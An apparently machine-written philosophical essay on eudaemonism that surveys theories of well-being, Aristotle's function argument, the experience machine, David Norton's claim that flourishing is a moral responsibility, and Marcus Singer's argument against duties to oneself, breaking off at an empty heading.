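# Eudaemonic ethics: well-being as a moral responsibility and as a standard for technology

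## What eudaemonists mean by well-being

Eudaemonism is the view that ethics starts from the question of what a good human life is, and that such a life consists in developing and using one's capacities well. The name comes from the Greek *eudaimonia*, a life that goes well as a whole, usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing". Nearly all the moral philosophers of Greece and Rome accepted the view in some form, according to Gåvertsson's *Eudaimonism*, a course text from Lund University. Augustine and Thomas Aquinas brought it into Christian thought, the medieval theologians Duns Scotus and William of Ockham attacked it, and Immanuel Kant rejected it in the eighteenth century. Some modern defenders go further than the Greeks did. The American philosopher David Norton held that each person has a moral responsibility to realise their own particular excellence, which he called a *daimon*.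 Other writers use flourishing as a standard for judging institutions and technologies.

### Theories of well-being

In everyday speech "well-being" suggests health. Philosophers use the word more broadly, for what is good for a person in itself and not only as a means to something else. Friendship plausibly counts, but money does not, because it is useful for what it buys. Being good is also different from being good for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of the serenity of a Vermeer painting, which is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, but whether giving it was good for the giver remains an open question.

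Hedonism is the view that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, valued pleasures chiefly by how long they last and how intense they are. It follows that an oyster with some faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a fulfilled human being who lives to eighty, a conclusion many people reject.

Desire theory is the view that well-being is getting what one wants, or would want if well informed. Economists favoured it because people's choices reveal their preferences, while pleasure and pain are hard to measure. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above everything to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. This is the standard problem case for desire theorists, because they have to accept that counting grass is the best life for her.

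Objective-list theory is the view that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, a contented recluse who has never missed having friends still lacks something good. Critics call this view elitist. Some defenders respond with a mixed theory, on which friendship benefits only people who want or enjoy it.

Perfectionism is the view that a being's good lies in developing the capacities characteristic of its nature. It can explain why an item belongs on an objective list of goods. Knowledge, for example, is good for people on this view because the capacity to know is part of being human. Aristotle's eudaemonism is perfectionist, and most later perfectionist theories descend from it.

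### Eudaimonia and the function argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that Aristotle treated the word "eudaimonia" as a substitute for "living well". The English word "happy" often describes a mood, but to call people *eudaimon* is to judge how they live and not simply to describe their state of mind. This is why Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, declines to call a child happy and says that adults who do so are congratulating the child on its prospects. He also considers Priam, the king of Troy, who prospered into old age and then lost his sons and his city. He thinks no one calls a man happy whose life ended like that.

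Eudaimonia is also the end at which deliberation stops. People choose honour, pleasure and virtue partly for themselves and partly because they expect to live well by means of them, but nobody chooses to live well in order to get honour. Aristotle admits that calling happiness the highest good is close to a platitude, since everyone agrees with it but people disagree about what happiness is. He offers the function argument in Book I, chapter 7, to say more about what happiness is.

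1. If a thing has a function (*ergon*, its characteristic work), its good lies in doing that work well. Aristotle's examples are a flute-player and a sculptor.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, and it would be strange if a human being as such had none.
3. The human function must be something peculiar to humans. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason. ("Soul" here means the set of capacities that a living thing has.)
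4. A good performer does the same work as any other performer, but does it well. A lyre-player plays the lyre, and a good lyre-player plays it well.
5. To do something well is to do it with the excellence, or virtue, appropriate to it.
6. The human good is therefore "activity of soul in accordance with virtue", and if there are several virtues, in accordance with the best and most complete.

Aristotle then adds "in a complete life", because one swallow does not make a summer.

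Premise 2 looks weak at first sight. Boise State University's *The Function Argument* (2021), a teaching handout, reconstructs it as two appeals to absurdity: it would be absurd if every craftsman had a function but the human being had none, and likewise if every organ had one. But wholes do not generally inherit functions from their parts. For example, everyone in a town may have a job without the town having one. Also, a carpenter has a function because other people want tables, but no one commissioned human beings for a purpose.

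Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle's Function Argument*, replies that a thing's function, in Aristotle's sense, is how it does what it does, not its purpose. In *The Human Good*, a lecture handout, Korsgaard gives the example of a radio, whose purposes include broadcasting music and reporting the news, but whose function is roughly to turn electromagnetic waves into sound. A living organism has a function in this sense even though nobody made it for a purpose. Its function is to maintain its own form by feeding itself as it wears out. The function of human beings is to make rational choices, because that is how they go about living. On this reading, premise 2 is much easier to accept.

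The standard objection to the step from premise 3 to the conclusion is that what is distinctive of humans need not be good for them. The British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that humans are also unusual in lighting fires and in having sex regardless of season, but nobody infers that a good life consists in doing more of either. A related worry remains even if reason is special. Someone may agree that a good specimen of humanity is virtuous but deny that virtue is good for the specimen, whose own good might lie in pleasure, power or honour.

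Korsgaard's account contains a reply to both worries. Reason matters because it shapes how people use all their other capacities, not because other animals lack it. People eat, mate and light fires as things they have decided are worth doing. The reply to the worry about the gap is that "good" and "good for" both refer to a thing's function. A radio is good if it has the properties that let it work well, and something is good *for* the radio if it helps to keep it working. If a human being's function is to act on a conception of what is worth doing, then acting well on it is itself the benefit, rather than a means to some further one.

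A hedonist can still reject this last step, on the grounds that functioning well as a chooser is different from being well off. The function argument does not refute that position. Much of Aristotle's own case comes later in the *Ethics*, in portraits of virtuous and vicious people that let readers ask whose life they would rather have. The function argument also does not establish which traits are virtues. It gives a reason to think that living well requires some excellence in the use of reason, but not that it requires courage or justice in particular.

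### Virtue and external goods

*Aretê*, the Greek word behind "virtue", means excellence of any kind, and Aristotle divides human excellences into two groups. Intellectual virtues, such as practical wisdom, come mainly from teaching and experience. Virtues of character, such as courage, justice and temperance, come from habit. Aristotle thinks people are born able to acquire these virtues but become just only by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. A person who has these virtues also enjoys acting on them. Someone who returns a lost wallet while wanting to keep it has self-control, which Aristotle ranks below virtue.

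Having a virtue is not enough for eudaimonia, since a person can have one while asleep. Aristotle remarks that the crowns at Olympia go to those who compete, not to the strongest and most beautiful people present. This emphasis on activity explains why he thinks luck matters. Generosity requires money, and public service requires some influence and allies. Aristotle calls friends, riches and political power external goods, and says they serve as instruments of virtuous action. Health, which he classes among the goods of the body, matters for a similar reason. He goes further and says that some losses, such as the death of one's children, take the lustre from a life.

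The paper *Wishing for Fortune, Choosing Activity* describes a disagreement among scholars about how Aristotle relates external goods to happiness. Some think he widens his definition of happiness to include them. Others think he limits happiness to virtuous activity and treats external goods as something it needs. On either reading, misfortune can seriously damage a person's happiness. Aristotle says that a good man who suffers misfortunes like Priam's will never be miserable, because he will never do anything hateful or mean, but that he will not be blessed either.

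### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, shows where the theories differ by imagining a device that can give people any experiences they like. A user floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain and feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Users choose their experiences in advance and, once inside, believe that everything is really happening. Everyone else may plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick thinks people should not plug in for life, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone long in the tank is kind or brave. Finally, the machine confines its users to a reality no deeper than the one people can build.

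A hedonist has to rate life on the experience machine above an ordinary life with less pleasure in it. A desire theorist will call it bad for anyone who wants to write a real novel, but good for anyone who wants only the feeling of writing one. An objective-list theorist will note that the user has no real friends and is mistaken about almost everything. A eudaemonist will object that the user does nothing and so, much like someone asleep, never exercises courage or generosity. Nozick returned to the case in 1989 and distinguished his point from desire theory. He wrote that contact with reality matters whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it matters.

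For decades many philosophers treated this as a refutation of hedonism. Most people do refuse the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent refused in a 2014 study by Weijers and 71 per cent in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven. But their reasons often don't count against hedonism. Weijers found that about a third of those who refused did not accept the terms of the story, for instance because they worried that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their duties to people outside. Readers are supposed to set those duties aside, and they concern what is right rather than what is good for the person in the tank.

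Status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, may explain much of the rest. When De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already on a machine and could leave it, the share who chose reality fell to as low as 13 per cent in one version. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, attributes such answers to this bias and to risk aversion. Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half a lifetime on the machine, and 55 per cent chose the machine. Stevenson suggests that people who answer these questions are weighing pay-offs and trade-offs rather than reporting what they think is good in itself.

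These findings weaken the inference from "most people refuse" to "reality is good for people in itself". They do not support hedonism, because a bias towards the status quo would explain staying on the machine as easily as staying off it. Several philosophers therefore ask people to compare two lives that feel exactly alike, one real and one simulated, instead of choosing whether to use the machine. Rowland found in 2017 that more than 90 per cent of participants preferred the real life for a stranger, but they were not given the hedonist's answer, that the two lives are equally good, as an option. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that the real life also benefits other people, so moral approval may be influencing the judgement.

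Hedonists can also reply that people who pursue pleasure directly tend to get less of it, so a belief that friendship and achievement matter in themselves may be useful and widespread even if it is false. The experience machine shows what eudaemonists believe about activity more clearly than the function argument does, but it gives someone who has thought about it and would still plug in little reason to give up hedonism.

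### Three claims and two senses of responsibility

A theory of well-being has by itself no direct moral implications, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Writers on eudaemonism nevertheless shift between three claims: that everyone aims at flourishing, that each person ought to flourish, and that others ought to help people flourish.

The claim that everyone does aim at flourishing is a psychological one. Aristotle appears to accept it, since he says that people do everything for the sake of happiness. Gåvertsson traces the main medieval objections. Scotus held that the will has two basic inclinations, one towards a person's own advantage and one towards justice, so some choices do not aim at the chooser's happiness at all. Ockham argued that people stop willing happiness when they think it out of reach, and that a free will must be free to refuse it. The argument from freedom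 is harder to meet, but Aristotle can answer the one about unattainable happiness by distinguishing wishing from deciding. People can wish for what they cannot have, such as immortality, but they decide only on what they think they can bring about. For example, they wish to be healthy and decide to exercise.

The psychological claim that people cannot help aiming at a good life does not establish that each person ought to flourish. People can aim badly, and aiming at a good life does not oblige them to succeed. The word "ought" can also express either advice or a moral obligation. A doctor who says that a patient ought to walk more is usually giving advice about the patient's interests, not accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Norton and those who agree with him mean something stronger than advice, and they need an argument for it. Kant thought that no such argument could start from happiness.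 He thought the ancient philosophers were wrong to determine the highest good first and then derive the moral law from it, because the law has to come first.

The claim that others ought to help people flourish also needs its own support. Aristotle takes it for granted. He writes that politics devotes most of its effort to making citizens good, and that lawgivers do this by forming their habits. But a person could believe that a gifted violinist ought to keep practising without believing that the neighbours must pay for lessons or that anyone may force the violinist to practise. One can hold a demanding view of what is good for people together with a strict rule against interfering in their lives. Nor does the duty to help someone flourish depend on that person's own duty to flourish, since parents owe a small child the beginnings of a good life long before the child has any duty to lead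 one.

"Responsibility" can mean a task that someone has, as a lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers on a beach, or it can mean liability to blame when things go wrong. If a swimmer drowns even though the lifeguard did everything possible, the lifeguard was responsible only in the first sense. So the claim that living well is each person's responsibility may mean only that each person has to do the work themselves, because nobody else can be brave or form friendships for them. It does not have to mean that people whose lives go badly are at fault.

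Aristotle's theory supports treating well-being as a task more than it supports blaming people who lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Aristotle says he held that people share much of the responsibility for acquiring and exercising the virtues, but also need the luck of having parents and fellow citizens who help them. Happiness also requires external goods, which depend on luck too. Aristotle observes that people praise a just man for his justice but don't praise happiness in that way, and instead call the happy man blessed. The fact that someone's life went badly is therefore not enough to justify blaming them for failing to flourish. It also matters whether they had the upbringing and the means to do better, and how much of the failure came from their choices.

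## The argument that living well is each person's responsibility

In two books, *Personal Destinies* (1976) and *Democracy and Moral Development* (1990), David Norton argued that living well is a moral responsibility. His argument is based on the daimon, his name for each person's own potential excellence. In Greek religion a daimon was a minor god or spirit, often one that watched over a particular person, and *eudaimonia* literally means having a good one. The philosopher Lee, who reviewed the earlier book for *Reason* magazine in *The Ethics of Self-Actualization*, quotes Norton's definition of eudaemonism, on which everyone "is obliged to know and live the truth to his daimon". Norton was more interested in how people differ than in what they all share, which was the focus of Aristotle's function argument.

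### Norton's argument

Norton (1990), in *Democracy and Moral Development*, spreads the argument over several chapters, but it comes down to five steps.

1. Every person has innate potential excellences, and these differ from one person to the next.
2. These excellences have objective worth.
3. Potential worth "inherently lays claim to actualization".
4. Potential worth cannot realise itself. The only person who can discover and realise it is the one who has it.
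5. So each person has a moral responsibility to discover their potential excellences and progressively realise them.

Norton uses "objective worth" to mean that the excellence, once realised, is good for other people as well as for the person who has it. Beethoven's music, for example, has enriched the lives of thousands of listeners. Most worthy lives benefit far fewer people, and the excellence need not be a talent in the usual sense. Norton mentions the capacity to love, fidelity, compassion and integrity, and says few people would claim that these go with high intelligence. He therefore thinks that his theory, unlike Aristotle's on some readings, is not elitist.

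Norton also distinguishes potentialities from possibilities. A person's potentialities are innate and always good. Possibilities include everything a person might do or become, and everyone has possibilities for every kind of evil. To explain why people realise the bad ones, Norton draws mostly on the Greeks, who thought that wrongdoers mistake something bad for something good. He adds an idea from Nietzsche, that some strong-willed people whose aspirations the world has frustrated take revenge by setting out to destroy what is good. The philosopher John Kekes had objected that most evil comes instead from habits that people acquired as children and never chose. Norton replies that this is also a kind of ignorance, because adults who act on such habits are living out an identity that others gave them and that they have neglected to examine.

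The responsibility has limits. People must generally obey the law, leave others room to pursue their own courses, and choose a life with a reasonable chance of producing something that others who lead worthy lives can recognise as valuable. Extreme circumstances may also stop someone from developing at all. Norton says that such people still have the responsibility but are proportionally less to blame for failing to meet it, and he argues that society owes everyone the conditions they cannot supply for themselves.

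### Character, rules and the stages of life

Norton thinks the idea of a duty to develop oneself sounds strange today because moral philosophers since Hobbes have mostly asked what the right thing to do is in a given situation, and looked for principles to settle it. He calls this an ethics of rules. The Greeks asked what a good life is, which leads to what he calls an ethics of character, because nobody is born with wisdom or courage. The two approaches differ in emphasis, since people need some character to follow rules, and those who have not yet developed much character need rules to restrain them.

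Norton finds the ethics of rules too undemanding. It treats most of the choices that make up a life, such as which job to take, which friends to cultivate or what to read, as outside morality so long as they harm nobody. Norton counts them as moral choices because they shape a person's character. He thinks someone can choose friends well or badly, and that the difference matters morally even when no rule applies, but he does not propose rules about whom to befriend.

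An ethics of rules also requires the same of everyone, so people with little moral development must be able to follow its rules. Anything better counts as supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Norton finds this hard to reconcile with the reports of heroes and saints, who often say that they only did their duty, although they don't think everybody has the same duty. The British philosopher J. O. Urmson, who had drawn attention to such reports, regarded this sense of duty as subjective, but Norton thinks heroes and saints really do have these duties. He compares a hero to a strong swimmer who can perform a deep-water rescue that a novice could not. He thinks that people acquire more duties as they develop, and that everyone has a duty to develop.

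What living well requires depends on a person's stage of life. Lee summarises the four stages in Norton's *Personal Destinies*. Children absorb what authority gives them. Adolescents search insecurely for their own aptitudes. Mature adults strive to express the aptitudes they have found, and old people come to terms with having no future. Norton gives most attention to adolescence, because adults who skipped the search make what he calls pseudo-choices. They marry or enter a career that others picked for them, without knowing the alternatives or themselves. He recommends trying things out, since nobody can know whether they will like playing the French horn until they start. One of his students spent a summer working in a law office and learned that becoming a lawyer would be a mistake.

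Klosko (1992), in a review of *Democracy and Moral Development*, agrees that liberal philosophers pay more attention to rules than to character, but thinks they are right to do so because people who disagree about morality, religion and politics need a stable framework for living together. Encouraging each person to develop does not, in Klosko's view, provide one. Klosko also complains that Norton says little about which ideals people should realise beyond autonomy, and asks "Autonomy to what end?" Norton could answer that a philosopher cannot list the ends because they differ from person to person. But then Norton's argument depends heavily on whether people can find out what their own ends are.

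### Den Uyl and Rasmussen's two templates

Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen, two American philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition, draw a similar contrast. Tosi explains in a review of their book *The Perfectionist Turn* that they sort ethical theories by two "templates". In the template of respect, ethics is chiefly about norms that let people live together. Den Uyl and Rasmussen place both Kantians and utilitarians here. The template of responsibility starts from "the existential fact that we must make something of our lives". In *Toward the Primacy of Responsibility* (2016), they take Stephen Darwall as a leading example of the respect view. Darwall holds that having a moral obligation means being answerable to people with the standing to make demands.

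Den Uyl and Rasmussen model the responsible person on the entrepreneur. Someone starting a business learns little from asking what others require of her, since she could do all of it and still waste every opportunity she has. In their view, everyone is in this position. They also compare moral and political rules to the rules of baseball. A player who breaks no rules is playing correctly but may still be playing badly, and the rules don't explain how to swing.

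Den Uyl and Rasmussen call their own theory individualistic perfectionism. *An Overview of Individualistic Perfectionism* (2016) defines flourishing as the exercise of one's own practical wisdom and lists six features of it. It is objective, so people can be wrong about what is good for them. It is inclusive, because it takes in all the human goods instead of one supreme good. It is individual, because it depends on who a person is as well as on their being human. It is agent-relative, meaning that whatever is good is always good for someone. It is self-directed, so nobody can impose it on anyone else. It is also social, because people can achieve it only among other people. A critic's essay, *Individualistic Perfectionism and Human Nature*, notes that claims like these are familiar from ancient ethics, but credits the pair with showing that an objective account of flourishing need not ignore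 what is particular to each individual.

Den Uyl and Rasmussen differ from Norton in treating the good as agent-relative. If a gifted person does nothing, Norton thinks that something of worth to other people as well has been lost. Den Uyl and Rasmussen can say only that the person has missed their own good. They also derive obligation differently, holding that flourishing is the ultimate end of human beings and that this end makes living wisely and virtuously our primary obligation. This is like a navigator's obligation to keep an eye on the chart. It is more binding than a suggestion, because nobody can opt out of having a life to lead, but a careless person who neglects it is not obviously guilty of a wrong.

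### Gewirth's two kinds of self-fulfilment

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth, in *Self-Fulfillment* (1998), distinguished two ideas that Norton tends to treat as one: aspiration-fulfilment, which is getting what one most deeply wants, and capacity-fulfilment, which is making the best of oneself. The two can coincide, as when a gifted teacher longs to teach. But someone may long to be a poet and have no talent for language, or be remarkably good with numbers and have no interest in them.

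Gewirth thought aspirations were an unsafe guide by themselves, since people can aspire to something trivial or cruel. Making the best of oneself requires a standard for what is best, and he found one in reason. He had argued in earlier work that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, accept that all other agents have rights to freedom and well-being. A person who makes the best of themselves will therefore respect those rights, whatever else they do. This gives capacity-fulfilment a moral minimum that applies to everyone, but it does not settle whether a mathematician who hates mathematics should continue with it.

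Norton believes that people have an innate desire to realise their innate excellences, so the right work for them is also the work they find deeply satisfying. If he is right, someone for whom the two seem to conflict has misread either their wants or their gifts. But this is an optimistic claim about human psychology, and his argument depends on it if people are to discover their excellences by noticing what satisfies them.

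### From potential to obligation

Even if everyone has potential excellences worth realising, it is not clear why anyone must realise them. Norton argues that a possible thing of value has a claim to exist, and that the person who could bring it about is therefore responsible for it. Other cases make this hard to accept. Few people think that a possible child has a claim on a couple, even if the couple know that the child would probably be happy and do some good. Similarly, a composer who has ideas for forty symphonies but time to write only nine has not wronged the unwritten ones.

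Den Uyl and Rasmussen try to close the gap by saying that capacities are by their nature directed towards their own realisation. Tosi calls this a "hardcore teleological premise", and it faces the same difficulty as Aristotle's function argument. Most adults could have more children than they do, and the capacity to have them has a biological purpose if any capacity does. Very few people would conclude that adults ought to have as many children as they can.

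In the rescue at sea, the strong swimmer has a duty that the novice lacks, which seems to give Norton better support. But the duty arises because someone is drowning. The swimmer's ability explains why the duty falls on this particular bystander, and on an empty beach the same ability would create no duty to swim. The example therefore shows that people who have developed an ability may have to use it when someone needs it, but not that they had to develop it. Someone will probably need rescuing eventually, which gives a town a reason to train lifeguards, but each resident can still reasonably ask why they should be the one to train.

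Norton also argues from debt. Everyone inherits a language, a body of knowledge and a set of practices from earlier generations. Nobody can repay the dead, so people should repay the debt by preserving and enriching the culture for those who come next. Each person may decide, in Norton's phrase, "in what coinage" to pay. The argument is appealing, and it explains why a life of pure consumption seems ungrateful. But it is doubtful that infants can incur a debt by receiving things they did not ask for. Even if they can, they could later repay it without realising their distinctive excellence. A man who neglects a great gift for sculpture but raises children well and pays his taxes has surely given something back.

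Norton does not claim to prove his starting point. He says that neither deduction nor observation can establish such a basic presupposition, and instead offers a "pragmatic vindication", which means judging it by what follows from adopting it. He expects that people who think of themselves as responsible for their own potential will make better choices and ask more of themselves. Perhaps they would, but useful beliefs can be false, so someone who doubts that the duty exists will still want a reason to think it does.

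This step still supports a weaker but useful claim. If developing a capacity would be good for someone and for others, that person has a reason to develop it. But people have many such reasons and cannot act on all of them. A reason of this kind becomes an obligation only when something else is added, such as a promise or another person's need. Norton also describes the responsibility as one that people owe to themselves, which raises separate difficulties.

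### How anyone would know their daimon

Norton thinks people recognise their daimon by a feeling. He uses *eudaimonia* to mean both the condition of living in harmony with one's daimon and the distinctive satisfaction that goes with it. Bates, who blogged about *Personal Destinies*, quotes Norton's description of the feeling as "being where one wants to be, doing what one wants to do". People who lack it always have their minds partly elsewhere. Norton holds that the feeling is present from the first steps on the right path, so a beginner can learn that the French horn suits them before they play it well.

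People respond very differently to the same activity. The psychologist Alan Waterman took up Norton's idea in *Personal expressiveness*, which explores why some people find that an activity expresses who they are, while others find it neutral or even unpleasant. Norton himself worked as an engineer before he taught philosophy, and he disliked drafting so much that he learned to hide his skill at it. He uses this experience against John Rawls, who proposed that people generally enjoy exercising their abilities, and enjoy it more as the ability grows or the task gets more complex. Norton observes that this is not true of someone who thinks all board games are a waste of time, because to them chess wastes more time than checkers.

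The feeling is still an unreliable guide. Many accomplished musicians hated their first years of practice, and many people are thrilled at first by something they soon give up. Worse, people can feel at home in something vile. *Can there be overly meaningful lives?*, a paper on conflicts between meaning and other values, gives the example of an SS soldier with a murderous and sadistic personality, whose work may well express who he really is. Norton would say that the soldier does not feel true eudaimonia. But we could know that only if we already knew that cruelty is not his daimon, and he was supposed to learn what his daimon is from the feeling.

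Norton has a better answer in his discussion of the American philosopher John Dewey. Dewey treated satisfactions as hypotheses about what is valuable. After enjoying something, a person should find out what makes it enjoyable, what it leads to, and whether it still seems good once they know this. A young man who enjoys the idea of medicine can work in a hospital, see how twenty years of the job have affected the people there, and revise his view. This is a sensible way to choose a career, and it doesn't depend on the idea that each person is born with a single ideal self. It works equally well if several different lives would suit someone.

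When we test satisfactions in this way, we can also draw on other people's opinions. *Rational Man*, Henry Veatch's defence of Aristotelian ethics, describes a man whose settled habits have made him nearly deaf to good advice. Observers can see that he is living unwisely, even though he cannot. Norton makes a similar concession when he compares students reviewing their own experience to beginners panning for gold, who are about to tip out the pan when an experienced companion points to the gold in it. Other people can therefore sometimes discover a person's potential, but only that person can realise it. A teacher, for example, can notice a pupil's gift but cannot do the pupil's practising. This supports the claim that living well is each person's own task, but not the claim that they are obliged to do it.

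### Bad gifts and rival gifts

Some people have a talent for deceit. They read others quickly, keep their stories straight and stay calm when questioned. If innate potential creates an obligation, they would seem obliged to become better liars. Norton replies that deceit is only a possibility, not a potentiality, because potentialities are always good. But a talent for lying may be as innate as a talent for music, show itself as early and be as satisfying to use. It is hard to see how he knows that deceit is not a potentiality without first judging that it is bad.

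Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, describes this as a dilemma for perfectionists in general. If they say that people should develop every capacity in human nature, they have to include trivial ones, such as blocking the sun from someone's view, and nasty ones, such as deliberately tormenting others. If they include only the good capacities, they seem to be reasoning in a circle, because human nature was supposed to explain what is good. Gilabert gives up the appeal to human nature and argues that people should develop their valuable capacities, whether or not these are natural or distinctively human. For example, someone who could acquire a cat's night vision would have no reason to refuse it just because humans are not born with it.

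Gilabert denies that this version is circular. Claiming that a capacity is valuable is different from claiming that a certain person should develop it in a certain way. The capacity's value explains why developing it is good for her, while her doing well by developing it is evidence of its value. The gifted liar, for example, has valuable capacities, such as quick perception of other people, a good memory and composure under pressure, and could use them as an actor, a nurse or a hostage negotiator. Using them to defraud pensioners is a bad way of developing good capacities. Norton could accept most of this, but if a capacity's value is the whole reason to develop it, it no longer matters whether the capacity is innate, and "daimon" becomes only a name for whatever is worth doing with one's abilities.

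Having several good gifts raises a different problem. Norton accepts that choosing one life rules out others and that nobody can actualise every value. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Jean-Paul Sartre, that the choice among values is therefore arbitrary, since most people find that some values attract them and others do not. But suppose that a woman could be an excellent surgeon or an excellent cellist and that both attract her equally. If each potential has a claim to be realised, she will fail in her responsibility whichever she chooses. If she may choose between them, the claims are weak enough for her to set one aside by preference. Norton would presumably say that she has to realise one or the other. This is reasonable, but it is a requirement to do something worthwhile with her life, and it does not come from any particular potential.

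Lee raises the problem of rival claims for society as a whole. Norton expects people's different excellences to complement one another, so that each person supplies what others lack. This works only if enough people can realise themselves by doing all the tedious and dirty jobs. If too few people have a daimon suited to cleaning drains, for example, others will have to spend their days on work that does not express their excellence. It would be harsh to say that these people have failed in their moral responsibility.

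### What the ancient eudaemonists claimed

Norton presents his view as a revival of Greek ethics, though he admits to making it more democratic and to allowing many kinds of good life where Aristotle, on one reading, recommends only contemplation. He says less about a larger change, which is his claim that people have a duty to flourish. Aristotle did not argue for such a duty. He assumed that people already want to flourish, and wrote for readers who wanted to know what flourishing is and how to achieve it. In the ancient view, someone who pursues wealth at the expense of everything else is making a terrible mistake about his own good. He may also wrong other people, but his failure to flourish is not a further offence.

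Socrates comes closest to what Norton needs. At his trial, as Plato tells it, he says he would keep questioning people even if the court offered to release him on condition that he stop. Norton identifies the authority Socrates obeys with his daimon, meaning his true self. Plato's text fits this reading badly. Socrates says that the god at Delphi assigned him his work, as a commander assigns a soldier a post. He also mentions a private divine sign, but says that it only ever holds him back from acting. If Socrates has a duty to live as he does, it comes from the god's order, not from his own unrealised potential.

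Cicero offers a better precedent for the idea that people should live according to their individual natures. In *De Officiis*, a work on duties that draws on the Stoic philosopher Panaetius, he advises everyone to hold to their own gifts, so long as these are "peculiar only and not vicious", even when other careers would be better and nobler. Den Uyl and Rasmussen use the passage as the epigraph to their overview. The słowa "not vicious" exclude a gift for deceit, and Cicero does not derive this restriction from the gifts themselves. He puts universal human nature first and lets individual nature guide the choices it leaves open. His reason for following one's own nature is also milder than Norton's. He is discussing propriety, the kind of consistency that makes a life seemly, which people tend to lose when they copy someone else's nature.

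### A violinist who prefers an easy life

Suppose a 22-year-old violinist, whose teachers think she could be a soloist, gives up playing. She takes an undemanding job in a town by the sea, swims before work and has long dinners with her friends. She has no dependants and has not agreed to give any concerts. When her teachers protest, she replies that she knows how good she could become but prefers the life she has.

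Under an ethics of rules, her choice raises no moral question. Norton would want to know how she feels when she plays. If the violin is to her what drafting was to him, a skill and not her daimon, she is right to leave it, but she should keep looking for work that is truly hers. If she loves playing and is only avoiding the effort, he would say she is failing in her responsibility. Her contentment would not persuade him otherwise, because he thinks people who lack self-knowledge can enjoy getting the wrong things.

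Den Uyl and Rasmussen would ask whether she has used her practical wisdom. Friendship, health and leisure are real goods, and a sensible person of her temperament might give them more weight than achievement. They would judge her differently if she had drifted into the same life because it was easiest, but they would not let anyone compel her to play in either case. For Gewirth, she may have fulfilled her aspirations while leaving her greatest capacity unused, so how well she has done would depend on which kind of fulfilment we consider. Aristotle would give her teachers the least support. He denied that amusement could be the point of life, but in the *Politics* he thought that free citizens should not train to a professional standard in music, since professionals perform for the vulgar pleasure of an audience.

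Her teachers may be right that she is mistaken about her own good. She could be afraid of failing, for example, or too young to know that long dinners will not satisfy her at fifty. These are reasons to advise her to wait or keep practising for another year, and a friend who noticed them ought to say so. But they do not make her choice morally wrong because, as Heathwood points out, how morally good a life is differs from how well it goes for the person living it.

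She would have an obligation if the story were different. If she had accepted a scholarship on the understanding that she would perform, she would owe something to the people who paid for it. If her gift were for surgery and the town had no surgeon, her neighbours' need would be a strong reason against taking the easy job. In the story as it stands, her choice is still a loss, because nobody will hear the music she could have made, and it makes sense to regret that. But people also regret that Schubert died at thirty-one, which was nobody's fault, so regret alone doesn't show that she did anything wrong.

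The case against her would be stronger if she had stopped seeing her friends, took no interest in her work and let each day go by because that was less trouble than deciding anything. Norton's complaint would then have force, though it would have little to do with the violin. She would have stopped trying to lead her life, unlike a woman who knowingly chose the sea and her friends. People are much more plausibly responsible for taking charge of their lives than for developing their greatest gift, and the contented swimmer may be taking charge of hers.

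## Whether anyone can owe it to themselves to live well

Norton says people owe it to themselves to develop their excellences. People use the same idea in ordinary speech, as when someone tells a friend in a miserable job that they owe it to themselves to leave. In 1959 the American philosopher Marcus Singer argued that nobody can literally owe themselves anything, and most philosophers who have since defended duties to oneself have tried to answer him.

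### Singer's argument

A duty to oneself is a duty that a person owes to themselves. A self-regarding duty is any duty about how one treats oneself, and a person may owe it to somebody else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* gives the example of promising a friend to stop wearing tacky hats. The duty concerns only what the promiser wears, but the friend is the one who can complain if the promise is broken. Almost everyone accepts that self-regarding duties like this one exist. Some philosophers also believe in duties that people owe to nobody. A utilitarian might say that a gloomy man ought to cheer himself up because this would add to total happiness, but not that he wrongs anyone in particular by staying gloomy.

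Singer's argument concerns only duties that people owe to themselves. It has three premises.

1. If A owes a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. Anyone who has a right against A can give it up, which releases A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

Suppose Ann has a duty to herself. By premise 1, she has a right against herself. By premise 2, she can give up this right and release herself from the duty. But premise 3 rules this out, which is a contradiction. Ann therefore has no duty to herself, and neither does anyone else.

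Debts show why the premises are plausible. If Ann owes Ben five dollars, she has to pay unless Ben forgives the debt. If she owed herself five dollars, she could forgive the debt whenever she liked, so it is hard to see how it would bind her. Thomas Hobbes made a similar point in the seventeenth century about a sovereign who can repeal any law: "he is free, that can be free when he will". Kant thought that a duty to oneself would be contradictory if the self that imposes it and the self it binds were the same self in the same sense.

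Singer took talk of owing things to oneself as a metaphor. On his reading, saying that a man owes himself a holiday is an emphatic way of saying that he has every right to take one and would be foolish not to. This explanation works well for holidays but is less convincing for a man who lets his colleagues humiliate him so that he can fit in. Many people would say that he does something morally wrong, even if he harms only himself. The philosopher Anita Allen objects more generally that a moral theory should explain what people say about duties to themselves, not discount it. But Singer's argument is valid, so his critics also have to say which premise is false.

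### Duties that nobody can waive

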